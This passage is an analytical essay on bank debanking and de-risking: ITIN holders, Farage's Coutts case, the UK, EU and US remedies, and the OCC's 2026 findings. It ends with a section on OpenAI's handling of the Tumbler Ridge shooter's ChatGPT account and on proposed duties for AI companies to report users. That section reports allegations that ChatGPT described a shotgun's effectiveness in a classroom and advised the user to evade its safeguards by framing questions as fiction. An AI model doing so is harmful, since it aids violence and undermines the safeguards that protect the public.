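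An ITIN is weak evidence of anyone's immigration status. More than five million are active, and NCLC says holders may include spouses of American citizens, foreign researchers on visas and survivors of domestic violence. A bank could look at each customer's documents, but that takes time. Suppose a farm worker's account earns the bank $150 a year, ordinary checks cost $10, and the risk of a penalty costs $50 on average. The bank makes $90. If the advisory leads it to spend $120 a year on closer checks instead of $10, it loses $20, even though the worker's behaviour hasn't changed. A bank that drops all ITIN holders may break anti-discrimination law, according to NCLC, but few farm workers will sue.

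The evidence that immigration policy caused the closures is still weak. Many of the 20,000 customers probably lost their accounts before the advisory came out, because Berry's article appeared less than three weeks after it. Banks may have been reacting to earlier measures or may have had other reasons. The administration had been discouraging illegal immigrants from using the financial system since late 2025. It is also unclear how unusual the number is. A Senate Banking Committee memo reported 8,056 complaints about improperly closed accounts over three years, but most people who lose an account never complain, so the number of earlier closures could have been far higher. Figures on closures by type of identification, before and after each measure, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

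### Where refused customers go

De Koker and Casanovas argue that de-risking defeats its own purpose because refused customers still have to pay bills and send money. They turn to cash or to services with weaker supervision, where neither banks nor investigators can follow them. If De Koker and Casanovas are right, a bank that drops customers to reduce its own risk can increase the risk for everyone else.

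The argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence of how many people do this, partly because cash leaves so few records. Worldwide figures give it only limited support. Nance and colleagues note that remittances grew faster between 2016 and 2020 than in almost any other period since 1990, which would be surprising if a large share of senders had switched to cash. Growth in remittances to India or Mexico could still hide such a shift among Somalis. Oxfam's finding that transfers to Somalia fell doesn't settle the question either, because money missing from the figures may be reaching families by another route or not at all.

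Some immigrants in the United States seem to be leaving banks before banks drop them. La República's *El miedo a las deportaciones está alejando a inmigrantes de los bancos* (2026) attributes this to fear of deportation and reports that the share of loans going to people with no credit history fell by more than 70% between 2024 and 2025. That group includes many young citizens, and lenders may have become stricter, so the figure is an imperfect measure of immigrants' choices. NCLC's *Top 10 Reasons Why Recent Trump Administration Efforts to Debank Immigrants* (2026) warns that people without accounts must carry large amounts of cash, which exposes them to theft.

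How much investigators lose depends on which customers leave the banking system. If the London cleaner gives her £60 to a friend flying to Hargeisa, the police lose a record they would probably never have needed. But a man financing a militia can send his money with the same friend, and then no bank will report him, so investigators won't find his name in the suspicion reports.

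## Closed accounts from Coutts to the American debanking orders: what remedies customers have

A customer who loses his account can use cash, find another bank, or contest the decision. To contest it, he usually needs to know the bank's reason, which banks often don't give. Nigel Farage, the British politician best known for campaigning for Brexit, learned why his bank had dropped him, and his case led the government to change the law. It also made the word "debanking" widely known in Britain. Debanking means refusing or closing a customer's account, and people use the word mostly when they dispute the reason.

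### The file on Farage

In June 2023 Nigel Farage announced that his bank was closing his personal and business accounts without giving a reason, and that several other banks had turned him away. The bank was Coutts, a NatWest subsidiary for wealthy customers. On 4 July the BBC, citing an unnamed source, reported that he no longer had enough money at Coutts to qualify for an account.

Farage then made a data access request, which obliges an organisation to give a person the information it holds about him. Coutts sent him about 40 pages, including the minutes of a committee that had discussed him in November 2022. According to the file, his business was large enough at the time to justify keeping him, but the bank planned to drop him as a customer when his mortgage ended. The committee thought his public views were "at odds with our position as an inclusive organisation".

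Alison Rose, NatWest's chief executive, admitted discussing Nigel Farage's account with the BBC's reporter and resigned on 26 July. Peter Flavel, the head of Coutts, left the next day. The BBC apologised for its story.

NatWest hired the law firm Travers Smith to investigate. The firm's report of October 2023 found that the closure was lawful and mainly commercial, because Coutts was losing money on Farage, and that concerns about the bank's reputation, including over his public views, had supported the decision. It criticised how Coutts told him, how his complaint was handled and the disclosure to the BBC. The finding on motive deserves some caution because NatWest paid for the report, but it is consistent with the file if the mortgage was what made Farage worth keeping as a customer. In March 2025 NatWest apologised to him and settled on confidential terms, so no court decided whether a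 British bank may drop a customer for his opinions.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British banks' conduct, asked 34 firms about account closures in the year to June 2023. None reported closing an account mainly because of the customer's political views. The most common reasons were inactivity and concerns about financial crime. But the FCA relied on the firms' own descriptions, and if Travers Smith's reading is right, Coutts could honestly have reported that it closed Farage's accounts for commercial reasons.

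Farage had a television programme and money for lawyers. He was also lucky that nothing in the committee's discussion had to stay secret. If Coutts had suspected him of laundering money, it could have withheld the relevant pages, and he would not have known whether they contained a report to the National Crime Agency or hostile remarks about Brexit.

### What a British customer can do

A customer normally starts by complaining to the bank. If the bank's final answer doesn't satisfy him, or doesn't come in time, he can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances and can award compensation or tell the bank to put things right. The decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it. The ombudsman can also accept evidence from the bank in confidence, so she can read a file that the customer may not see.

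A customer can make a data access request for free, and the bank normally has a month to reply. Data protection law lets the bank withhold information if releasing it would be likely to prejudice the prevention or detection of crime. Requests are therefore most useful to customers whose accounts were closed for reputational reasons, and least useful to those wrongly suspected of a crime.

The Equality Act 2010 forbids banks to refuse a service because of a customer's race, nationality, religion or belief, among other characteristics. Courts have extended "belief" to some serious philosophical convictions, but support for a political party doesn't automatically qualify. The Payment Accounts Regulations 2015 also forbid banks to discriminate against consumers over payment accounts because of their political opinions. Customers still have to show that their opinions were the reason, and they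 may need the bank's file on them to do so.

The same regulations require a group of large banks to offer a basic account to people living legally in the UK who don't qualify for a standard one. The account covers wages, bills and cash withdrawals, with no overdraft and no fee for ordinary use. A bank must refuse if opening the account would break money-laundering rules. Only consumers have this right, so it would not have helped a money-transfer firm such as Dahabshiil.

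Businesses have to rely mainly on their contracts. In *N v Royal Bank of Scotland* (2019), a payments company sued in the High Court after RBS froze and closed its accounts without notice because the bank suspected that some of the money in them came from fraud. The judge accepted that the suspicion was real and that the circumstances were exceptional enough for the contract to allow immediate closure. The company lost, even though it had many innocent customers and closing all its accounts at once did great damage to its business.

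The government's response to the Farage affair took effect on 28 April 2026. Banks and other payment firms must now give at least 90 days' notice before ending an open-ended account contract, up from two months. They must also explain the decision in enough detail for the customer to understand it, and say how to complain to the ombudsman. The rules cover only contracts made from that date, so most existing accounts remain under the old ones. Banks can also give less notice or explanation in some cases involving serious crime, or where an explanation would be unlawful, for example because it would tip the customer off.

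These exceptions are hard to avoid, but they weaken the secrecy they are meant to protect. When banks explained almost nothing, customers could infer very little from silence. If banks routinely explain ordinary closures, a customer whose account is closed without explanation or notice can guess that he is under suspicion.

### The European right to a basic account

The British basic account comes from an EU law, the Payment Accounts Directive of 2014, which still applies in the EU. The directive gives anyone legally resident there, including asylum seekers and people with no fixed address, a right to a payment account with basic features. The bank must open the account or refuse it within ten business days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give its reasons in writing and explain how to complain, unless doing so would conflict with national security, public policy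 or money-laundering law.

The directive also limits when a bank can close such an account. The permitted reasons include deliberate use for illegal purposes, two years without a transaction, false information in the application, and the end of the customer's legal residence. A bank can't close the account over the customer's politics or because the customer brings in too little money.

Under this right, a bank needs a reason on the list to refuse a customer, whereas normally the customer has to find a reason why the bank must serve him. But the exception for money laundering is broad. A cautious bank can say it could not complete its checks on a refugee with few documents, and he may find that hard to disprove.

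### Few rights in American law

American customers are in a weaker position. Most account agreements let the bank close an account at any time for almost any reason. Neither the Constitution nor federal statutes grant a right to banking services, according to The NewsLink Group (2026), and courts have had few occasions to develop one. A customer who suspects that a false report to FinCEN caused the closure can't sue over the report, and the bank can't tell him whether it exists.

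Lending law gives more protection. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, religion, sex, national origin and several other characteristics. It also entitles a rejected borrower to the main reasons for the refusal. But it does not protect political opinion and covers only credit, so it does little for someone who has lost a current account. If a bank relied on a report from an outside agency, such as one that records closed accounts, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the bank to tell the customer, who can get a copy of the report and dispute any errors.

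The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer finance, describes how it now enforces these laws in *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans and Fighting Debanking*. It is checking whether lenders send proper refusal notices, and it has dropped every case based on disparate impact, the theory that a neutral rule can be illegal if it harms one group more without good reason. In April 2026 the agency issued a rule that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow such claims, according to Goodwin's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Scale Back ECOA Protections*. Suppose a lender turns away everyone with an individual taxpayer number. Even if most of them are immigrants from a few countries, a rejected borrower who relies on the Act would now need evidence that the lender intended to discriminate.

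Customers have a better constitutional argument when the government pressed the bank to drop them. The NewsLink Group notes that the federal appeals court in Washington recognised an interest in access to a bank account when payday lenders challenged Operation Choke Point, an Obama-era campaign that discouraged banks from serving them. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court let the National Rifle Association pursue its claim that a New York official had violated the First Amendment by pressing insurers to cut ties with it. Both cases concern officials' conduct, and neither makes a bank liable for its own choice.

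Florida, Tennessee and Idaho have passed "fair access" laws against discriminatory debanking, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Federal and State Efforts Intensify Focus on Debanking*, and other states are considering similar laws.

### The executive order and the first OCC findings

Executive Order 14331, which President Trump signed in August 2025, requires federal regulators to find banks whose policies have led them to restrict services because of a customer's political or religious beliefs, or lawful business. Cooley's *OCC Releases Initial Findings From Debanking Review* explains that regulators must remedy past cases as well as prevent new ones. They can fine banks or refer cases to the Justice Department. The Small Business Administration, which guarantees loans to small firms, ordered its roughly 5,000 lenders to check their account closures and loan refusals for political motives,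 according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Opens ‘Debanking’ Probe Even as Employees Remain Sidelined*.

The order gave customers no new right to sue. It works by changing the regulatory risks banks face, as did the pressure that first made banks cautious.

In December 2025 the OCC, which supervises national banks, published preliminary findings on the nine largest. OCC (2025) found that between 2020 and 2023 the banks had restricted nine kinds of business: Arctic oil, coal, firearms, private prisons, payday lending, tobacco, adult entertainment, political campaigns and digital assets. Some restrictions barred lending, while others only required a senior employee to approve the customer. One bank had restricted sectors whose activities were legal but "contrary to [the bank's] values". At several banks, bad press about a customer could lead to extra review.

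Adam Levitin, a law professor who specialises in consumer finance, called the report a "nothing burger". According to Banking Dive, he said that the OCC had found only extra review and no evidence that anyone was denied service, and that the banks' conduct was entirely legal. The first point went too far even then, since the findings included banks that had declared they would not serve companies earning a certain share of their revenue from coal. His legal point is stronger, because no general federal law stops a bank that dislikes coal from refusing to serve a coal company.

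The law firm Winston & Strawn raises a different complaint in *OCC Releases Preliminary Findings From Debanking Investigation*. It points out that many of the policies matched what the OCC's own examiners used to look for when they assessed "reputation risk", the danger that bad publicity would hurt a bank. The OCC's report didn't mention regulators' role. The OCC had announced earlier in 2025 that its examiners would no longer consider reputation risk.

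### What the October 2026 report added

The OCC published its full report on 14 October 2026, after reviewing nearly 100,000 complaints and receiving about 50,000 documents from the banks. According to *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026), all nine banks had policies between 2020 and September 2025 that may have led them to deny or limit services because of customers' beliefs or lawful business.

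It also named individual cases, which the December findings had not. Brown (2026), in *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics*, describes several:

- PNC declined to give a media company a line of credit in 2021 after employees objected to its conservative owners.
- Capital One turned away groups that supported abortion rights, an education group whose political arm had endorsed Democrats, and a gun rights organisation.
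- JPMorgan Chase repeatedly refused commercial services to a conservative retailer, and employees later removed references to its politics from internal records.
- Bank of America tried to revive its relationship with a private prison company after Trump returned to office, although the risks to its reputation had hardly changed.

These cases rebut Levitin's complaint that nobody had been denied anything, and they show that the refusals affected customers on both sides of politics. The JPMorgan case is the most worrying for anyone who hopes to contest a closure, because a customer's right to see his file is of little use if employees have edited it.

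Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, called the report "irrefutable evidence" of discrimination. The report supports the claim that some refusals were political, but doesn't establish how many. The OCC acknowledged that it could not fully measure debanking or its cost to customers, and not every case showed that politics caused the refusal. At TD Bank, employees raised concerns about the views of an anti-immigration charity that wanted a pandemic relief loan, but the charity withdrew its application because it didn't qualify.

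### Crime risk, reputation and politics

Banks answer that the law requires them to vet customers for financial crime and that regulators may be mistaking some of this vetting for prejudice. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump regulator finds US lenders may have denied service* reports that the accused banks deny political bias and cite risk management. JPMorgan told Brown that its policies prohibit political and religious discrimination and that it has improved its practices. The bank also agreed with the administration that years of regulatory scrutiny had made the industry too cautious. The Bank Policy Institute, the large banks' lobby, wants supervisors to focus on material financial risk instead of reputation.

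The defence fits some of the nine sectors much better than others. According to the OCC's preliminary findings, banks often cited financial crime as the reason for their limits on digital assets. Those assets can move across borders quickly, and their owners are sometimes hidden, so a bank could sensibly ask an exchange how it checks its customers. No similar financial crime risk explains a refusal to finance oil drilling in the Arctic.

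One way to tell the reasons apart is to ask what information would have changed the bank's decision. A bank that fears laundering should become more willing to serve a customer who proves where his money comes from. PNC's employees objected to the media company's owners because of their opinions, so no bank statement could have resolved the objection. If a bank asks for no documents, or gets good ones and refuses anyway, its stated concern about financial crime looks like an excuse. The OCC accepts that money-laundering rules can justify a refusal but warns that banks could use them as a "pretext".

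The test won't sort every case. A bank may reasonably decide that checking a small customer costs too much, as Barclays may have done with some of the money-transfer firms. More information wouldn't help such a customer, because the bank doesn't want to pay to have it reviewed. A customer's bad reputation can also be evidence of crime. A newspaper story about bribes, for example, is a good reason to look at the account, even if it also embarrasses the bank.

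A bank's reputation also affects its safety. Public Citizen, a consumer group, objects to the ban on considering reputation, citing Credit Suisse, the Swiss bank that failed in 2023. The Swiss regulator said weak money-laundering controls helped cause the scandals that lost the bank its customers' trust. This example supports letting supervisors consider a bank's own misconduct, but it is a much weaker justification for turning away a lawful customer because other people disapprove of him.

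### Subpoenas, the CFPB and the lawsuits

In June 2026, before the OCC had finished its inquiry, Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney for Washington, opened her own investigation of JPMorgan, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and other banks, according to *US Attorney Pirro Opening Probe of 'Debanking' by America's Biggest Financial Institutions* (Lucas, 2026), which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report. Her office has sought records and data on account closures, Ni reports. With subpoenas, prosecutors can establish why a bank closed an account more reliably than a customer can with a letter, because they can compare many files and question the people who wrote them. But it is unclear what crime a bank commits by closing an account because of the customer's politics.

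The CFPB had started looking for evidence of debanking in 2025, when most of its enforcement staff were idle under a stop-work order. Mondaq's *Debanking Developments* describes an internal email that told CFPB lawyers to report any evidence from the past five years that firms had opened or closed accounts on the basis of religion, politics or lawful business. After the OCC's October report, the CFPB promised action against the large banks, one of its few enforcement moves under the present administration, according to Compliance Week's *CFPB targets debanking practices after OCC report* (2026). Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* warns that this could exceed the CFPB's authority and break its promise to avoid novel legal theories. The risk is greatest for political refusals, which lending law doesn't cover, but the CFPB can rely on a decades-old rule if a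 bank failed to send a rejected borrower a proper notice.

Payment companies may be the next to face action over debanking. The NewsLink Group reports that in March 2026 the Federal Trade Commission warned the largest payment processors that helping their member institutions debank people might itself be illegal.

The best-known private lawsuits come from Trump and his business. The Trump Organization sued Capital One in March 2025 over accounts that the bank closed in 2021, and in January 2026 Trump sued JPMorgan and its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, alleging that the bank closed his accounts for political reasons. Both banks deny that politics was the reason, and JPMorgan was still contesting the claim when the OCC published its report in October. Even if Trump could prove the motive, he would still need a law or a contract term that makes closing accounts for that reason unlawful. As president,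 he can also direct the banks' regulators. The more than 20,000 people whose sudden account closures Berry described in June have no comparable leverage, so a settlement with Trump would be little guide to an ordinary customer's chances.

### Two announcements in two days

On 13 October 2026 the OCC fined Bank of America $750 million for weak money-laundering controls. Gould promised "swift and significant action" against any bank without an effective programme. The next day he accused nine banks, including Bank of America, of refusing lawful customers, and said he was not confident their recent reforms would be enough.

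A bank can meet both of Gould's demands by monitoring every account properly and judging each customer on his own conduct. The OCC faulted Bank of America for leaving payments unmonitored and filing reports late, and a bank can fix both problems without closing any accounts. The second report condemned banks for refusing customers over their views or their line of business, which does nothing to catch launderers.

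Penalizing banks for closing innocent customers' accounts, as well as for keeping launderers, could improve their decisions. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a customer is a launderer, and that keeping a launderer would cost the bank $1 million on average in penalties. Keeping this customer then has an expected cost of $10,000. If closing an innocent person's account costs the bank nothing, it will close this one, and it has no reason to spend even $500 on finding out whether the customer is guilty. Now suppose each wrongful closure costs the bank $10,000. Closing the account then has an expected cost of $9,900, almost as much as keeping it, and a $500 check that settled the question would save the bank more than $9,000.

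The actual penalties are much less equal. Bank of America paid $750 million for the first kind of mistake, while the OCC, after reporting on the second, promised to consider changing its rules. The new pressure is also selective. A bank that drops a conservative retailer or a gun maker now risks a subpoena, but one that drops a farm worker because of his taxpayer number may think it is doing what the government wants. Banks may respond by protecting the customers officials care about and closing other accounts as before. Bank of America's renewed interest in the prison company suggests that banks can adjust quickly to a change of government.

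A bank caught between the two demands also has trouble defending itself in public. If it closed a politician's account because of suspicious payments, it cannot reveal that it filed a report on him. The OCC's examiners, unlike journalists and the customer, can read such reports and check whether the suspicion was genuine and came before the complaints about his politics.

### Remedies that don't warn criminals

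The useful remedies correct mistakes about innocent customers without tipping off guilty ones, who could then move their money. Some do this much better than others.

| Remedy | What it does for an innocent customer | Risk of warning a criminal |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Lets him correct a factual error or expose a bad motive | High if the reason is a suspicion of crime, otherwise low |
| Longer notice | Gives him time to find another bank | High, because he can empty the account |
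| Appeal to someone who sees the file | Tests the bank's evidence without his having to see it | Low |
| Guaranteed basic account | Keeps wages and bills moving while he argues | Low if the account has tight limits |
| Damages | Compensates him and makes the bank more careful | Low once any investigation is over |

Being told the bank's reasons would have helped Farage a great deal, but it is less useful to a customer the bank suspects, because the law prevents the bank from answering honestly. The bank can often achieve the same benefit by asking questions before it decides, which may let an innocent customer clear himself without learning that his account was at risk.

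Notice helps a small firm that needs weeks to move its payroll, but 90 days would also give a fraudster time to move stolen money out of his account. The bank could keep paying ordinary bills during the notice period while holding back the suspect sum, as British law now allows. An innocent customer would then keep most of the benefit of the notice.

Damages come too late for a family that can't pay the rent, but a claim for damages can force the bank to explain its suspicion at trial, as Jayesh Shah's case against HSBC did. Few customers can afford a trial, and high damages for every mistaken closure would push banks to keep customers they have good reason to suspect. A better rule would make the bank pay damages only when it closed an account without making reasonable checks.

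A basic account can't keep a money-transfer company in business, but it limits the harm to an ordinary person when every other remedy fails. It also limits the harm he can do if he turns out to be guilty, because an account that takes in only wages and benefits and can't send money abroad is of little use to a launderer. Investigators also keep a record of his transactions, which they would lose if he went back to cash.

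An independent reviewer with access to the file comes closest to solving the problem. She can see that a committee remarked on Brexit or that an analyst confused two people with the same name, and she can order the bank to reconsider without disclosing what she read. But the customer can't answer evidence he doesn't know about, so the reviewer has to look for the innocent explanation on his behalf. If the baker's bank closed her account over the $80,000 from abroad, the reviewer might notice that nobody had asked the baker about the money. The reviewer could tell the bank to ask, and the baker could produce the letter about her aunt's estate without learning whether the bank had ever reported her.

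## OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge account: when an AI company should report a user

In June 2025 OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account of a Canadian teenager, Jesse Van Rootselaar, but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the secondary school, and then herself. No Canadian or American law required OpenAI to report anything, whereas a Canadian bank must report a customer it has reasonable grounds to suspect of laundering money.

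OpenAI's software had flagged Van Rootselaar's conversations describing scenarios of gun violence, according to Giansante, in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O’Leary (2026), wrote that human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned her for breaking the policy, but found no "credible and imminent planning" that would justify a referral. About a dozen employees debated what to do, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by The Standard. Some thought the posts pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities, but the leaders decided against it.

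After the ban, she used ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who come back, but it missed this account, and the company found it only after her name became public.

The conversations remain private. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, complained that OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The company is also fighting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

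In September *Mother Jones* published what it said were details of the chats, which The Canadian Press summarised in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). ChatGPT allegedly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction. If that is accurate, ChatGPT helped her, and the chats also gave OpenAI a warning. But it isn't clear whether OpenAI's reviewers saw those exchanges in June 2025, so any verdict on their decision must be provisional.

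### What each threshold would have required

OpenAI's rule tested whether a threat was both credible and imminent. The first test depends on how likely an attack is, much as the bank thresholds depend on how likely a crime is. The second depends on when the attack will happen, which makes no difference to a bank's duty to report. Van Rootselaar attacked about eight months after the ban. Even a reviewer who was sure in June that she would attack a school the following February could have doubted that the attack was imminent. Any sensible person would have reported her anyway, but a rule that mentions imminence makes reviewers more likely to set aside a serious danger because it seems distant.

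The Canadian threshold for banks, reasonable grounds to suspect, would have been easier to meet. Several employees who saw the posts thought they pointed to real violence, which is good evidence that the suspicion was reasonable, even though some colleagues disagreed. But if the posts read like a story and didn't connect the violence to her own life, the leaders could fairly have treated them as a red flag that needed more facts.

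| Test | What it asks | The account in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rule at the time | Credible and imminent planning | No report |
| OpenAI's rule by February 2026 | A credible and imminent risk, even if the user never mentions a target, means or time | A report, according to OpenAI |
| Actual suspicion (English banks) | Someone seriously thinks crime is possible | The worried employees tell the officer in charge of reports, who reports if he agrees |
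| Reasonable grounds to suspect (Canadian banks) | Facts and reasons that a similarly trained person would probably accept | Probably a report, depending on what the chats contained |

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its rule for reporting users with advice from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts, and that it would refer the same account if it found it today. The company made that judgement after it knew about the shooting, and outsiders can't test it without the chats. O'Leary's letter dates the work with the experts to "several months" earlier, which may mean before the attack. If so, OpenAI could have reread the accounts it had banned under the old rule. In March, Evan Solomon, the AI minister, asked it to reread every message it had flagged in the past year, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026).

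OpenAI also closed the account for a policy violation but would have needed much more evidence to call the police, whereas a bank reports on fairly weak evidence and can keep the customer. One reason for the difference is that a bank's report usually goes into a database and the customer may never learn of it, while a report of planned violence may bring officers to someone's door. Van Dort concedes in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that a surprise visit from the police can escalate and cause serious harm.

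That justifies some caution about referrals, but closing the account isn't a good substitute. Van Rootselaar could tell from the ban that OpenAI had noticed her, but the police learned nothing from it. She then moved to an account that OpenAI had not connected to her, so the company didn't know whose activity it was monitoring.

### Proposals to copy the banks

In an article on the website of CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, Danielle Giansante compares AI companies with banks and with health professionals, who have duties to report dangerous patients. The view is her own, not the clinic's. Neither banks nor health professionals set their own threshold for reporting. A company that sets its own, and faces no consequences for getting it wrong, will tend to do nothing. The comparison is a good argument for letting someone other than OpenAI write the rule, but it doesn't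 establish that the threshold should be as low as the one for banks.

Some commentators want an intermediary between AI companies and the police. The law professor Robert Diab, in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, describes their model as an independent commission with trained threat assessors. Companies would report to it as Canadian banks report to FINTRAC, which decides what to pass on. Van Dort proposes something similar for the United States, a tipline that would consult a body of experts before anyone called the police.

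*Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025), written a year before the shooting, compares two American reporting laws, the Bank Secrecy Act and the law on child sexual abuse material. The child abuse law requires online services to report the material they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), but doesn't require them to look for it. De Mello Barreto warns that this can discourage monitoring, because companies only have to report what they find. Meta reports such material from public Facebook feeds, but it can't detect it in encrypted WhatsApp messages. AI companies could likewise move their models onto users' own devices, where the companies wouldn't see any conversations.

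Banks faced the same temptation, and regulators responded by punishing banks such as TD for failing to monitor, regardless of what their employees knew. For AI, de Mello Barreto would allow a limited version of the banks' record-keeping. Software would scan only for set signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. The company could not send the state unflagged conversations in bulk, and would delete what it had collected after a fixed time unless a warrant required it to keep the data. The police could not use the data for lesser crimes, and people could sue if their data was misused. These limits would protect most users, but the software might also have missed Van Rootselaar, since a shooting by one person is not the kind of catastrophe the proposal covers.

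An older proposal applied customer checks to computing power instead of conversations. In October 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim suggested a "know-your-customer" scheme for cloud companies, which would identify customers buying enough computing power to train the most advanced AI models and report high-risk customers to the government. The same month, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained certain large models. The department published a proposed rule in January 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked Biden's order a year later.

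Egan and Heim's scheme resembled the currency transaction report more than the suspicious activity report, because a cloud company can measure computing power much as a teller counts cash. The scheme did not cover people who only use a chatbot. Identity checks on those users might have exposed Van Rootselaar's second account, but they would also have required everyone else to show identification, even to ask harmless questions.

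### Diab's objections

Diab notes that police had gone to Van Rootselaar's home on several mental health calls and that doctors had hospitalised her against her will more than once. Officers had also taken guns from the household, but the guns' lawful owner, who was not Van Rootselaar, petitioned to get them back. Because the authorities already knew all this and OpenAI knew only what she had typed, Diab doubts that the main failure was the company's and suggests that reformers look first at mental health and crisis care.

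His central objection is that an AI company that reads chats for threats has to interpret what someone means and predict what they will do. A bank, by contrast, looks for signs of a crime in payments, and when an internet provider finds an image of child abuse, the image itself is illegal. Chats are harder to interpret because people ask chatbots to help with crime novels, act out video games or listen while they vent about their lives. Professionals find threats hard to assess even when they consider a person's intent, capability, psychiatric history, criminal record and access to weapons. AI companies usually have almost none of this information, only fragments of language.

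Diab argues that a legal duty would also make companies report too much, since a company unsure about a user could protect itself by referring her to the police. The police, who already struggle with the volume of digital evidence, would have to collect the missing context themselves. To illustrate the scale with invented numbers, suppose 30 of a chatbot's 300 million users are planning a serious attack. The company refers 20 of them to the police, along with one in 100,000 of the other users. The police receive about 3,020 referrals, of which about one in 150 concerns someone planning an attack.

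Reporting some users also affects everyone else. People use chatbots to think through painful feelings in private. If they believe that anything they type could lead to a police report, they will hold back or stop. A conversation might have calmed some of those who stop.

Diab does not think an intermediary would solve these problems. He accepts that one could reduce over-reporting and make it clearer who is accountable, but it would still work from fragments and depend on companies scanning millions of private conversations. He thinks a reporting duty would turn technology providers into private predictors of violent crime, and that they are bad at predicting it.

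Diab prefers voluntary standards. In March Solomon obtained assurances from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company would open a direct line to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), use outside experts to improve its review of high-risk cases, and look again at old ones. Diab wants governments to negotiate similar agreements with other AI companies.

### How well the objections hold up

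The point about fragments is a stronger argument against asking a company to decide whether a threat is real than against asking it to pass on a suspicion, because the police held the context OpenAI lacked. Officers who knew about the guns and the hospital stays might have taken a report of violent chats much more seriously than OpenAI's reviewers could. UKFIU adds similar context when it checks a bank's request against police files. An intermediary with access to those files would have more than fragments to work from, but it would need a legal right to see them.

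British Columbia goes much further in the lawsuit it filed in California in September, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). A call could have helped, but the police had already intervened several times without preventing the attack, and the province sued without having seen the chats.

OpenAI already does the scanning that Diab objects to. In June 2025 its software was searching for violent misuse, and employees read what it flagged. A duty to report what they found would not by itself have exposed Van Rootselaar's words to anyone new inside the company, but it would have made the police more likely to see them. That is a real loss of privacy, though a smaller one than the start of general surveillance. Diab's objection would be stronger if the law also required companies to scan, or punished them so heavily for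 missing someone that they scanned far more than they do now.

Van Dort accepts that borderline cases would stay hard under any rule. Under the proposed tipline, companies would still have to report clear threats, and experts would take over the doubtful ones. Van Dort also cites the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to promptly inform the authorities of content that suggests a serious threat to life or safety. But that requirement applies to services that store what users post, and it is debatable how far it covers a private conversation with a chatbot.

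Of the objections to a reporting duty, over-reporting has the most support from the evidence on banking. AI companies may come under the same pressure as banks to report defensively, even without a reporting law. Several victims and their families have sued OpenAI, and a large award would lead other companies to report anyone who sounded dangerous. A statute could limit this by protecting companies that follow a reasonable procedure, even if they miss an attacker.

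How police handle referrals also matters as much as how many they receive. In the invented example, checking 3,020 names against police records would take little work and disturb few people, while sending officers to 3,020 addresses would frighten many people who had only been writing fiction.

### Bank records and private conversations

American bank customers have little constitutional protection when the government seeks their records. The Fourth Amendment restrains government searches that violate a reasonable expectation of privacy, but the Supreme Court helped to establish in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that people generally have no such expectation in information they voluntarily share with a third party, such as a bank. Two years earlier, the Court had upheld the Bank Secrecy Act. De Mello Barreto gives three reasons for that ruling: the Act gave the government no direct access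 to records without legal process, it covered only particular kinds of transaction, and the records had a clear connection to law enforcement.

Users also share their chats with a company, but courts have protected some digital records more strongly. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that emails deserve more protection than ordinary business records, even though an outside company stores them. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court extended protection to location data that phone companies hold. Courts applying *Carpenter* have considered how revealing the data are, how much they cover, and whether collection is automatic and hard to avoid.

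The first two points apply strongly to chats. A bank can infer from a payment that someone sees a psychiatrist, while a chatbot company may have a record of what he would tell the psychiatrist. The third point applies less strongly because people choose what to type, although that choice will matter less as AI becomes part of ordinary work software. De Mello Barreto concludes that the safeguards in the Bank Secrecy Act might not be enough for chats, and that blanket monitoring would be constitutionally suspect.

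The Fourth Amendment is a much greater obstacle to some bank-style duties than to others. It doesn't stop a private company from reading its users' chats. Appeals courts have also upheld the duty to report child abuse material because it leaves companies free not to search, and one of them wrote that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". A duty to report what OpenAI had already found would probably survive on the same reasoning. A duty to monitor would be much more vulnerable, yet banks have to monitor so that they can't profit from not knowing what their customers do. American lawmakers may find it easiest to copy only the reporting duty, which works badly without monitoring.

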